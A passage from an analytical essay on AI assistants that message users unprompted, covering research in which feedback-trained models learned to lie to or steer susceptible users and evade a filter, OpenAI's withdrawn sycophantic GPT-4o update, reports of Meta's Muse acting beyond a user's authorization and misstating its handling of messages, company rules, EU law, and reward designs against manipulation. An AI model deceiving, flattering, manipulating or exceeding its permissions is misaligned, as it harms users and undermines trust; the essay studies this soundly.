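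Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding ordinary safety training. This made little difference to the harmful replies, even when it supplied up to three-quarters of the training data, but the model scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting, where the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

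When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the replies, but it is still a warning against accepting an assistant's own paternalistic explanation. A model that had learned to send the curry prompt to get taps might well write that a tired person needs a hot meal.

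These results show what a model can learn in training if some users are susceptible, but not how many such users there are. The researchers made some simulated users susceptible, and in the main experiment the users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible. But removing that hint didn't change the result, and larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful. The setting where users asked whether to try something risky was less realistic, as the researchers admit, because users who took the risk always had a good experience.

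The curry prompt requires much less than this. The assistant only has to use the user's calendar to find the evenings when she is easier to persuade, which works on ordinary people as well as gullible ones.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

A milder version of the problem reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days, people were posting examples of the model praising bad ideas and agreeing with whatever they said, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

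In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update without a specific test for sycophancy in its approval process.

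OpenAI changed several things at once, so the problem can't be attributed to the ratings alone. The company also didn't report that the model had singled out susceptible people, as the model in the simulation did. But the episode shows that a developer can add users' approval to the reward, see approval rise in a trial, and still have to withdraw the model within days of releasing it.

Later research suggests that the pull towards flattery is strong. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments, participants who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Selecting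 a model by ratings or return visits would therefore have favoured the flattering one, even though it served users worse.

Asking a user the next day whether she endorses the prompt on reflection might not catch this either, if she still believes the flattery. The test requires that she know the relevant facts, and a thumbs-up button can't give her those.

### What the record shows about Muse

Little is public about how companies tune current assistants, but Muse users can open many of its files. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions in those files. They direct Muse to infer users' goals, including ones they have never mentioned, and to identify which kinds of prompt work best on each person. One of the instructions includes the example, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

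This closely resembles the rule behind the curry prompt. The sentence is an example in an instruction, not a record of a real user, and it leaves "better" undefined. She might be free to read messages after ten or too tired to argue with them. The software would write the same note in both cases, which is the kind of indifference Klenk condemns in his account of manipulation.

According to TIME, the instructions also direct Muse to remove names and other identifying details from what it learns and then share general lessons, such as when its nudges are most persuasive. Meta didn't dispute the findings. It said Muse remembers what matters to people so it can be helpful, and that it uses the anonymous lessons to improve the product as a whole.

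Users who know about the files can look up what Muse has noted about them, and David Singleton of Meta has said the company wants them to be able to. TIME doubts that most users know about the files, and those who don't get no more help from them than from the explanation page three menus down.

Other instructions come closer to deception. In voice mode, Muse must never call itself "AI" and must avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions or isn't human. More generally, Muse is told to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by noticing things like inside jokes. When a user asks Muse to forget something, it must not point out that the original message may still be visible in the chat. Meta says people stay in control of what Muse knows and can always tell it to forget specific things.

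These instructions show that Meta planned for Muse to withhold certain facts, including some that affect how much a user should trust or confide in it. TIME doesn't report that the instructions led any user to make a particular choice. That may not matter if the attempt alone counts as manipulation, but trying to create closeness is still different from trying to sell dinner.

Many of the other complaints about Muse concern privacy. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees for *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). One employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters, working with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute,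 reproduced the access on an Android phone and an Apple laptop.

The reminder itself was harmless and perhaps even welcome, since it steered her towards her own sister and earned nobody a commission. She objected to how Muse had learned of the message. The runner, however, connected every app that the curry prompt draws on, so the problem there is how the assistant uses what it learned.

Employees also told colleagues about messages concerning orders they hadn't placed and bank balances that weren't theirs. Paul couldn't establish whether Muse had leaked other people's data or made it up. Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, which it had already dealt with. It also said that Muse can access other apps only with people's explicit permission. *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026) reports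 a further reply from Meta that employees often test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have. That is a good reason to be cautious about the internal posts, but it doesn't explain the access that Reuters reproduced.

The reports of unwanted purchases therefore concern purchases that may never have happened. The clearest case of Muse making a deal its user hadn't followed is a sale. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a man who let Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer the man's address and arranged a pickup without his realizing that anyone was coming. Meta is investigating, and it isn't clear whether Muse exceeded its permissions or relied on approval he had already given. Either way, this was a failure of authorization, because Muse bypassed his judgement rather than influencing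 it.

Paul mentions that an Inc. Magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Muse also made false statements to a writer about what it was doing with his messages. Such statements could make a user trust an assistant more than she should, but they aren't evidence that Meta tuned Muse's prompts to mislead.

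### What the companies stand to gain

Meta has a clear commercial interest in how people respond to Muse. It plans to earn a cut of transactions and sells subscriptions to people who want more than the free version offers. Paul reports that the company hopes for billions of dollars in revenue from AI, with Muse at the centre of the plan. Meta has disclosed that about a quarter of the people who have set up an account return each day. A streak prompt would raise that daily return rate whether or not people needed the assistant.

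Which prompts benefit a company depends partly on how it earns money. With a commission, it earns money when the runner orders the curry, whereas with a subscription it earns the same whether or not she buys dinner, as long as she renews. OpenAI, which offers dots to paying subscribers, has less reason to push any particular purchase but plenty of reason to keep people in the habit of using the assistant. A subscription can therefore encourage useful reminders about tablets, but also ones that mainly show the user how useful the assistant is.

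Advertising would add a motive to learn as much as possible about her. Meta says that Muse doesn't share conversations with Meta's advertising systems, and that people can opt out of having their interactions used for training. But the company has chosen differently elsewhere. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* documents the change in Facebook's policy. EPIC (2025), an American privacy organization, objected to Meta's plan to use AI chats for advertising because they can reveal a person's relationships, mental health and political views. Neither source concerns Muse or is evidence that its data reaches advertisers, but they show why some people doubt that the separation will last.

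EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* adds that the word "agent" may lead people to think the software has a duty to act in their best interest, when it has none. The runner might then trust it the way Breakey's car buyer trusts the friend who sells cars.

Meta's main safeguard against unwanted spending is that Muse asks before it buys anything. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate program called Sentinel determines whether an action can go ahead, has to stop, or needs the user's approval. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones. But a company that earns a commission also benefits when users approve out of habit, and Sentinel, as Axios describes it, doesn't check why Muse suggested the purchase.

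None of these reports documents Muse steering someone towards a purchase because Meta would profit. Meta does have that incentive, and the instructions show that Muse records when nudges work. To connect the incentive to those records, an investigator would need to know whether Meta counts a completed purchase as a success when it updates Muse, which Meta hasn't published.

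## The rules that companies and legislators have written

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave. The European Union and California have passed laws that cover some of the same behaviour. Most of these rules are written for conversations that the user starts, so applying them to an assistant that texts people unasked takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's instructions to its models

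OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of instructions for the models behind ChatGPT and other products, with sample conversations that the company labels compliant or in violation. Most instructions have a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule. Developers and users can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly. The assistant can set aside a guideline because of context alone, including what it knows of the user's history. An assistant that remembers a lot about a user therefore has more grounds to do so.

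The quotations below come from the edition of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. Both deal mostly with teenagers, and the August revision also covers false premises and the limits of a model's abilities. Neither description mentions messages that a model initiates, and both revisions came before OpenAI launched dots.

Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI forbids a model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. These examples cover most of the complaints about the curry prompt, but the rule concerns the model's own agenda, and earning the commission is the company's aim.

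A root-level section called "No other objectives" bars the model from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In the example, a user who is short of money wonders about upgrading from the free plan, and the compliant reply is that the free plan may well be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that this section commits the company to optimizing responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The streak prompt is meant to get the runner to open the app on more days, so it would break that commitment unless the visits do her good. Someone has to judge whether they do, and users' own ratings are a poor guide, as Cheng and colleagues found with flattery.

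Developers who build their own products on the model have more freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other stores, and the assistant is right to steer a customer back to the shop's goods. A restaurant's assistant could presumably recommend the restaurant's curry. Customers expect a restaurant to promote its own food, but the runner has less reason to expect promotion from software that keeps her calendar.

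### Honesty and closeness

OpenAI's rule against lying also forbids withholding information that would materially change what the user understands. The model must also never "covertly pursue goals in a way that materially influences" its content or interaction patterns without disclosure and consent. Timing reminders for evenings when the runner seldom refuses is surely an interaction pattern. But OpenAI requires disclosure and consent only "at the relevant authority level", which may be the developer's, so a developer could agree to the timing rule without the runner ever hearing of it.

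A user might ask her assistant why its dinner suggestions always come after long days. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should decline to answer if the developer has explicitly marked the timing rule as confidential. OpenAI prefers a refusal to a lie, but it considers revealing confidential information worse than either. Its example is a secret instruction not to use the word "delve", and keeping a secret that trivial does little harm. But when the secret is the reason for a message, the policy prevents the user from learning what she needs to know to judge the message.

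"I've missed you" conflicts with several of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI bans even white lies and tells the model not to pretend to have feelings. Those are user-level rules, so a developer could override them, for instance to create a fictional character. A stricter, root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", forbids the model to "proactively escalate emotional closeness" by being unduly familiar. In its example of a violation, a user mentions feeling lonely and the model's reply includes "talking to you makes me so happy". This section is mainly about dependence, so a message could break it even if the user understood exactly what the company was doing. The count of days in the second half of the streak prompt doesn't clearly break any of these rules.

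OpenAI also has rules about ending a conversation. A model should ask questions to help the user, not merely to keep her talking, and when she says goodbye it should say goodbye too. Replying "Is there anything else I can help you with?" is a violation, though far milder than the replies De Freitas and colleagues collected from companion apps. Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which arouses curiosity much as the "one more thing" hook did.

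### When a model should speak first

OpenAI's clearest examples of unrequested messages involve a camera. In these examples, a user streaming video walks away from a lit stove. The assistant should say nothing at that point, and telling the user not to leave a pan unattended would break OpenAI's rules. Once dark smoke comes from the pan, the assistant would break the rules by staying silent. In unclear cases, OpenAI tells the model to wait until there is enough sign that danger is imminent.

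The interruption rule seems to imply the opposite, but it compares speaking now with never speaking. If a warning that prevents a fire has a value of 10,000 and a needless warning has a value of −2, the rule tells the assistant to speak whenever the probability of a fire exceeds 2 ÷ 10,002, or about 0.0002. An assistant that is still watching can instead wait for smoke and lose little by the delay, which spares the cook a warning every time she turns away. Waiting does more harm with the run prompt, because the rain arrives at six.

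The duty to interrupt covers danger of death or injury, so it doesn't apply to one short night's sleep. A guideline against unprompted personal comments is more relevant to the bedtime prompt. In one example, a pupil asks for help with algebra while a television is on in the background, and OpenAI calls it a "presumptuous judgment" to suggest turning it off first. Advising someone to stop working at 1 a.m. or asking "Long day?" is a similar remark.

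By contrast, under another guideline, "Highlight possible misalignments", the model should briefly mention when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals and then respect her decision, without becoming "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". This is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism, and it would allow one bedtime message if she had said the meeting mattered to her.

OpenAI's example is more forceful than the guideline. A user who is "SO OVER" their job plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. The compliant assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home, holds off drafting the letter, and suggests alternatives. OpenAI labels simply writing the letter a violation. Yet the user may have thought about the savings for months, and the assistant has given an old remark more weight than a present request. It could have written the letter and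 mentioned the deposit in one sentence. Saghai holds that steering needs more justification when it concerns the course of a person's life, which also counts against withholding the letter.

OpenAI's rules on autonomous work, though written for actions rather than messages, suggest a better basis for reminders. Before a model takes on a long task, such as booking a trip, it and the user must agree on which goals it may pursue, what it may spend and when it has to stop and ask. Each agreement must have an expiry time. Under similar rules, the runner could agree to reminders about running on dry weekdays until the end of March, after which the assistant would have to ask again. This would address the concern of Nallur and colleagues about users who consent once and never get a chance to reconsider.

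### The model and the product around it

All of these instructions are for a model, but a reminder may also depend on other software. OpenAI acknowledges that its document "describes the model, not the entire product", which also includes features such as memory.

Suppose a separate scheduling program has learned when the runner gives in. At nine o'clock it prompts the language model to write a friendly line about her usual dinner. The prompt doesn't mention the commission or the timing, so the model conceals nothing and has no agenda. It writes "Your usual is one tap away", which breaks none of its rules. The scheduler makes the manipulative choice, and the model's instructions don't apply to the scheduler.

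Some of OpenAI's promises apply to the company itself. It says that people using its own consumer products should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour, and that personalization should never override anything above the level of a guideline. A promise about prompts sent to users would also have to name the scheduler, the data it uses and the result it is meant to maximize.

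### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, published in 2023, was a list of short rules for choosing between responses. *Living constitutions* (2026) reports that the rules drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version is 79 pages long, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), and relies more on broad values and good judgement than on rigid rules.

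In the current constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Anthropic also accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. The runner would probably endorse relying on an assistant to remember her tablets, but perhaps not to decide when she has worked enough.

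| Rule | Nearest philosophical idea | Does it reach messages the model starts? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no agenda of the model's own | Hidden influence and false emphasis | Yes, but a developer's agenda may escape it |
| OpenAI: no pursuit of the provider's revenue | Indifference to the user's reasons | Yes for the wording, but a separate scheduler escapes it |
| OpenAI: no covert goals | The disclosure test | Yes, but the developer's consent may be enough |
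| OpenAI: no escalating closeness | Pressure, through emotional dependence | Yes, explicitly |
| OpenAI: mention conflicts with long-term goals | Soft paternalism | Doubtful, since it concerns a conversation under way |
| Anthropic: only legitimate means of influence | False emphasis | Yes, because it is general |
| Anthropic: caution about influence Claude wouldn't disclose | The disclosure test | Yes, if Claude knows why the message is going out |
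| Anthropic: only reliance that people would endorse | Endorsement on reflection | Yes, over a series of messages |

Anthropic's rule about disclosure differs from the disclosure test because Claude only has to consider whether it would be comfortable explaining itself, and the user may never get the explanation. The rule depends on the model's own view of its conduct, much as Noggle's account depends on the influencer's. The models that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified their harmful replies as good for the user, and a model that reasoned this way might be comfortable disclosing its influence. Having to tell the user would be a harder check to pass, because she could disagree.

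OpenAI argues that people can inspect and debate detailed rules, whereas an instruction to be "helpful and safe" would leave the hard decisions to the model. It also concedes that trustworthy behaviour will increasingly depend on qualities that rules can't fully capture. Both rules and judgment are useful for proactive prompts. A company can easily require that a message mention any commission, or that the assistant keep respecting a user's refusal, but it can't decide in advance whether finishing tonight's slides is worth losing sleep.

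### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans manipulation only when it meets all of several conditions. The AI system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

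The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques can apply whether distorting people's behaviour is the technique's objective or only its effect. A company can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody meant to distort behaviour, although the word "purposefully" in the Act leaves room for argument about systems that learned a technique by themselves. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 place lawful persuasion outside the ban.

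The curry prompt could meet most of the conditions. In the invented experiment above, some users ordered dinners they would have declined if they had known why the message was sent. One dinner isn't a significant harm, but the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. If the prompt causes four extra orders a month at $20 each, the runner spends an extra $960 a year, which might be significant for someone in debt. The streak prompt is even less likely to qualify, unless it contributes to something like serious dependence.

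A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. That list doesn't include tiredness after six meetings. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation is much broader and covers any weakness in a person's decision-making.

Consumer law may be more relevant to the runner's curry prompt. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, point out that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans hidden or misleading commercial influence. They warn that a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke could break this directive by nudging patients towards particular brands. The curry prompt's undisclosed commission raises the same kind of concern, and a complaint about it wouldn't have to meet the AI Act's test of significant harm.

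### Acceptable and manipulative reminders for patients

The stroke chatbot is meant to remind people at home to take their medicine and do their exercises. Two specialists in human–computer interaction drafted an analysis of the European rules that apply to it, and four legal scholars corrected the draft over three rounds until they all agreed. Marsfeldt and colleagues show how far such reminders may go by pairing an acceptable message with a manipulative one for each of six principles: autonomy, transparency, truthfulness, proportionality, care with vulnerabilities, and alignment with the user's goals.

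In the most instructive pair, on vulnerabilities, the acceptable message is "If you're feeling tired, you could try a shorter version of your exercises today," and the manipulative one is "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family." So an assistant may take a patient's tiredness into account to make things easier for her, but not to get an order, as in the curry prompt.

Under the rule on alignment with goals, "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" is acceptable, but "You should be walking 10,000 steps a day, get going" is not. The first message reminds the patient of her own decision and asks a question to which she can say no. Like Karlan and colleagues' savings trial, this is a reason for the run prompt to mention the runner's own goal.

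The pair of examples on transparency is less convincing. "Based on your rehab plan, it's time for your daily hand exercises" is acceptable, but "You should do your exercises now" counts as manipulation because it gives no explanation. Most people would call the second message bossy. It hides very little from a patient who knows her rehabilitation plan, and it isn't meant to make her feel guilty or afraid.

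Marsfeldt and colleagues also say the manipulative messages would lead to exclusion under the AI Act. That claim is too strong because, by their own summary, the Act bans only techniques that materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and one curt reminder would hardly do either. The claim is more plausible for "Taking your medication ensures you will never have another stroke", since a patient who believed it might ignore the symptoms of a second stroke. The principles are more useful as advice on writing good reminders than as a guide to what is illegal, and the researchers warn against treating the paper as a blueprint for compliance.

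According to one analysis of medical-device law, a prompt can attract regulation simply because it draws on the user's habits. A health chatbot that gives everyone the same daily tip is unlikely to count as a medical device, but one that predicts from a patient's behaviour that she is running low on a prescription and suggests a refill probably does. If the chatbot falls into class IIa or above, the AI Act also treats it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight.

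The prompt to take the tablets is more like a phone alarm, which Marsfeldt and colleagues say can help people take their medicine without being a medical device. If the assistant instead learned that the runner misses her tablets after late nights, and reminded her only then, it would bother her less often and might work better. But if its developer presented it as a way to manage her illness, it would probably need approval as a medical device. This legal difference is justified because a wrong prediction could leave her without a reminder on the night she needs one.

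### Reminders to take a break

Some reminders that users didn't request exist because a company or a legislature thinks people should use chatbots less. OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in 2025. That year, California passed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The reminder must appear at least every three hours during a continuing conversation and say that the chatbot isn't human.

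These messages have the same aim as the bedtime prompt but are much less personal. They arrive at fixed intervals, so a company can't time them to a user's habits or weak moments. They would work just as well if the user knew why they had arrived. They are easier to justify for children than for adults, because children are more likely to lose track of time and less able to judge the downsides of a long evening with a chatbot. The runner is an adult, so this part of the law doesn't require break reminders for her.

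Reminders at fixed intervals don't account for the user's circumstances. A teenager who talks to an AI companion for two hours before school and two more at night may never see a reminder, depending on how the operator defines a continuing conversation. Another who spends three hours working on a story she is proud of will get one.

Break reminders may lose their effect over time, as HeartSteps' suggestions to walk did. A child who closes the app when reminded may reopen it ten minutes later. An evaluation should therefore measure her total use over the day or week, and ask her later whether she was glad to be interrupted.

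In California, an operator can't test the reminder by withholding it from a random group of minors, because the law requires it. But three hours is the maximum interval between reminders, so the operator could randomly assign some children to get one every hour and others every three. It could also compare different wordings, though these need to be chosen carefully. A companion that told a child, "Time for a break! I'll be right here missing you", would deliver the reminder but also give her a reason to feel guilty about leaving.

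## Training an assistant to prompt without manipulating

A rule against using guilt changes how an assistant prompts users only if the developer builds the rule into the software or trains the model to follow it. Training makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. If a welcome reminder and a manipulative one earn the same reward, training can't favour the welcome one, whatever rules the company has published.

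### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) described an early method for training language models to offer help unasked. They recorded what people did on their computers, including keystrokes, mouse movements and web pages, and had language models suggest tasks that might help. Three annotators voted to accept or reject each suggestion, and the majority decided. Annotators could also reject every suggestion for a given moment if nothing in the record implied that the person needed help.

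Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,640 of these verdicts to predict how people would judge a suggestion. It agreed with the annotators in about 92% of 120 further cases, so it could judge new suggestions in their place. *Proactive Agent* gives the assistant 1 point if the user accepts its suggestion, or if it stays silent when she needs no help, and 0 otherwise.

The point for silence matters because a reward for acceptance alone would never favour saying nothing. But the researchers counted someone as needing help if the annotators accepted any of the suggestions for that moment. Suppose annotators would accept the curry suggestion on the runner's behalf after a long day. The formula would then treat the curry as something she needed, and an assistant that left her alone would score 0.

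Using annotators gives some protection against manipulation. They judge each suggestion calmly and on someone else's behalf, so they aren't tired when they assess a message timed to reach a tired user. A message such as "I've missed you" also gives them no task to accept. A company would lose this protection if it replaced the annotators' verdicts with data on which suggestions users tap. But even careful annotators can't mark a suggestion down for a commission they don't know about.

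It was also hard to train models to stay silent. After training, the reward model still rejected about half of the best model's suggestions. When Lu and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the judge instead, it approved every suggestion in the test cases where the person needed no help. Other researchers still use the trained reward model, for example to judge suggestions in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026).

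### Practising on simulated users

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ProPerSim*, replaced the single verdict with a score out of four. A language model plays a person with one of 32 personalities who lives in a simulated house. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant either recommends something or says nothing. Another model then awards up to one point for each of four criteria: fit with the person's preferences, frequency, timing, and communication and safety (including tone and privacy). The researchers based these criteria on a survey of 353 people and adapted the wording to each personality.

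At each of these moments, the assistant drafts two responses, one of which may be to say nothing, and the judge's scores determine which is better. The assistant trains every night by direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely. Over 14 simulated days, its average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3, and its recommendations fell from 24 an hour, one at every opportunity, to about six. Kim and colleagues call six an hour user-friendly, though that would be 96 in a 16-hour day.

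This score could detect some problems that acceptance misses. The streak prompt might lose the point for communication, and a fifth curry message in a week might lose the point for frequency. But the first curry message could earn full marks, because it suits the runner's tastes, arrives at dinner time and is polite. The judge has no information about why the sender chose that evening, and it scores the message before anyone could find out whether the runner was glad to get it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they use only immediate rewards, and suggest that later work add delayed ones such as long-term satisfaction.

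In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a much larger group of 1,000 characters, based on American census data, and gave each a week of activities. The characters reacted to an assistant's proposals and described the response they would have preferred. A small model learned from about 100,000 such examples to write the preferred response and to recognize which kinds of preference were involved, such as timing or how much control the user keeps. At this stage the model learns by imitation, without a reward.

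Real users' reactions come in later, when the assistant adapts to one person on her own phone. She can accept, reject or ignore a prompt, rate aspects of it from 1 to 5, and add a comment. The software treats the prompt as a mistake if she rejects or ignores it, or gives any rating below 3. It then compares the model's internal activity when processing the unwanted message with its activity when processing her description of what she wanted. It shifts the model's later activity accordingly:

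new activity = old activity + strength × (average for wanted − average for unwanted)

The strength increases with repeated complaints and fades without them. In simulations, this worked about as well as retraining the model for each user. In a study where 34 people responded to illustrated scenarios, their satisfaction and trust rose as the assistant adapted.

One of the ratings is about autonomy, so a user who feels pushed can report it. But the software adjusts only if she is dissatisfied. If the runner accepts the curry and skips the ratings, the software gets no signal to change the timing. If she reads "It's dry until six", thinks about it and decides to rest, the software may treat the message as ignored and count it as a mistake, even though it helped her decide.

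Xuan and colleagues admit that simulated users can't fully capture real people's hesitation, attention and judgement. Manipulative prompts exploit these traits, so a simulation may not show which messages take advantage of a tired person unless the developer deliberately makes some simulated users susceptible to manipulation, as Williams and colleagues did in their study of user feedback.

### Rewarding later endorsement

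A developer could instead base the reward on what users think of a prompt the next day. In this invented example, an assistant sends 1,000 people a plain running reminder, "It's dry until six", and another 1,000 a guilt-laden one, "Don't let yourself down again." People accept by tapping a button to say they will go. Later, everyone who accepted either endorses or regrets having received the reminder.

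| | Plain | Guilt-laden |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 300 (30%) | 420 (42%) |
| Accept and later endorse | 270 (90% of those who accept) | 231 (55% of those who accept) |
| Accept and later regret | 30 (10% of those who accept) | 189 (45% of those who accept) |

A reward based on acceptance favours guilt, by 0.42 to 0.30. The alternative is to multiply the acceptance rate by the endorsement rate minus the regret rate:

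plain: 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.24

guilt-laden: 0.42 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.042

The plain reminder now scores almost six times as high as the guilt-laden one. The guilt-laden reminder gets more people to say yes, but nearly half of them regret saying yes.

Waiting a day for each rating would slow training. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of a user's decision and asking for her feedback after she has seen them. This separates her rating from any false hopes the AI gave her at the time. In the paper's theoretical analysis, hindsight generally reduces misalignment. For reminders to go running, the simulation would have to predict how she will later feel about having been made to feel guilty, which is harder than predicting an external event such as rain.

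Even a score based on real endorsements can be misleading, depending on who answers. Suppose the developer asks the question inside the app, where people who regret a prompt are less likely to see it because they have stopped opening the app. Everyone who is glad of the prompt replies, but only one in five of those who regret it do. The guilt-laden reminder then appears to have an endorsement rate of 86%, and its score rises to 0.30, overtaking the plain reminder, which rises only to 0.29. If only satisfied users reply, both reminders appear to have 100% endorsement, and the score is the acceptance rate again.

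One fix is to divide by the number of people who received the reminder, counting those who don't reply as neither endorsing nor regretting it. If one in five regretful users replies, the plain reminder then scores (270 − 6) ÷ 1,000 = 0.264 and the guilt-laden one about 0.193. Contacting a random sample of those who didn't reply, and perhaps paying them to answer, would be better still.

The assistant could also change the survey answers. Suppose it follows each guilt-laden reminder with "You must feel so much better now", just before the survey, and this raises endorsement from 55% to 80%. The score becomes 0.42 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.252, which is higher than the plain reminder's score. This can happen without anyone planning it. If the company trains the assistant on survey results, any message that tends to come before a good answer will become more common. The research on flattering chatbots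 suggests that people often like such messages.

A developer can make this harder by having a separate service ask the question, in neutral words, at a time the assistant can't predict. The service should also tell the user the relevant facts, including what the company knew and what it earned. But the question also interrupts the user. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) uses simulations based on HeartSteps, the walking app, to study questions that can reduce later activity. Always asking worked best when the questions did no harm, but when they did a little harm, an algorithm that learned when to ask sometimes did significantly better than the alternatives.

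Even an independent survey can't correct for a slow change in what a person approves of. After a year of scolding, the runner might sincerely believe she needs it.

### Penalizing changes in what the user wants

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of slow change in systems that choose what people see online. A system rewarded for engagement over months can get more reward by shifting people's tastes towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

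They propose estimating these changes before releasing a system. A model learns from people's past choices how their tastes develop. The developer then uses it to simulate how a new system would change those tastes, and trains the new system on three scores added together:

reward = fit with her tastes now + fit with her original tastes + fit with her "natural" tastes

Her natural tastes are the ones she would have developed if the system had shown her items at random. A system that changes her tastes may still do well on the first term but will tend to lose points on the other two.

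In their simulation, where the researchers knew everyone's true tastes, the results were as follows. (Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

| What the system maximizes | Fit with current tastes | Fit with original tastes | Fit with natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| All three terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

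The system trained only for engagement showed people things that suited their changed preferences but that they would originally, on average, have slightly disliked. Adding the other terms to the training objective largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

The method depends on the baseline, and neither of these quite suits a personal assistant. If the runner's original tastes are the standard, the developer penalizes reminders that teach her to enjoy running, which is what she hoped for in June. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude. Using natural tastes allows for change, but it is strange to define them as the tastes people develop under random recommendations. An assistant allows a simpler comparison because it can stay silent. A company could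 randomly choose some users to receive no food suggestions for several months and see how their ordering develops. This would show only how users change on average, so the company would still have to guess what a particular user would have come to want.

The researchers also assume they know how tastes lead to choices. If a model is built on the assumption that people mostly order what they like, the runner's orders on exhausting evenings will register as a growing love of curry. More accurate estimates of her tastes wouldn't fully solve the problem of the curry prompt, because she has always liked curry and an assistant can sell it to her at a weak moment without changing her tastes.

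### Cutting the path through the user's state

Designers could also stop rewarding the assistant for what it gains by changing the user, which doesn't require them to decide which changes are bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls something "delicate" if designers find it hard to score and a system could easily harm it by trying to influence it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples, and the runner's feelings of guilt could be another.

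A reminder can lead to a run, and so to a reward, along two paths:

reminder → facts about the afternoon → run → reward

reminder → guilt → run → reward

An ordinary reward counts a run whether or not the reminder worked through guilt. A path-specific objective excludes the reminder's effect through guilt. The developer chooses a default action, such as silence, and estimates how guilty the user would have felt if the assistant had taken it. The developer then calculates what the reward would have been if the user had received the reminder but felt only that much guilt.

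In the invented example, 42% of people accept the guilt-laden reminder. Suppose that only 28% would accept it if the same words made them feel no guiltier than silence would. The developer scores the guilt-laden reminder at 28% and the plain one at its full 30%, so the plain one scores higher without anyone having to decide how much guilt is too much.

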